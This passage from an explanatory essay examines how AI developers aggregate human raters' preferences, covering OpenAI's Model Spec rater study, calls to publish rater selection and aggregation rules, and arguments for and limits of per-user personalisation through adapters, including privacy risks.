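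In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses on contested subjects, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI treated their answers as evidence and made the final decision itself, adopting some changes and declining or postponing others.

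OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The spec helps users understand what a model should do when instructions conflict, but it does not record who rated the model's answers or whose preferences prevailed when the raters disagreed.

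Coyne warns that companies can appear to pass responsibility to their raters while keeping control of the result. To let outsiders check who had control, a company would have to publish how it chose and screened raters, the size of each group, the aggregation rule and any weights. It could do this without identifying anyone if the groups were large enough.

### Giving users different answers

Developers could avoid part of the conflict by training models to adapt to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that an average reward can produce a model that suits no real person well. In the town-history example, giving each group its favourite response would give everyone a utility of 1, which no single response could do.

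Developers can personalise a shared model by adding a small set of trained parameters, called an adapter, for each user. Storing a full model for each user would be impractical. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters on one graphics processor. She also cites tests in which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style. These tests are good evidence that models can learn people's tastes, but they provide little evidence about disputes over what a model should tell everyone.

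The utilities in the example measure only what people think of the answers they receive themselves. Members of E may also care what members of M learn about the town. If M's version omits the expulsion, giving C to E doesn't address that concern. Personalisation works best when one user's answer makes little difference to anyone else.

On this basis, Gârbacea proposes that models can adapt their tone, length, format and level of expertise to the user, but must keep facts, safety-critical information and protections for other people the same for everyone. Value-laden subjects fall between these categories and need transparency and user control. On this view, a model could vary the style and detail of its town histories, but could not give a false account of the expulsion to suit a user's preferences. Whether a short history may leave out the expulsion is still open to dispute.

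Another reason safety rules need a common answer is that a person who wants help to harm someone else would choose a model without them, and the potential victim has no say in that user's settings. Developers also need defaults for new users, whose preferences the model doesn't yet know, and for documents that many people will read. Someone has to choose these defaults and decide how far users can change them, so personalisation reduces but doesn't eliminate the questions that need an aggregation rule.

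Personalisation also raises a privacy problem. Gârbacea notes that models can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. A developer that personalises answers to avoid recording raters' ethnicity may therefore hold equally sensitive information about its users.
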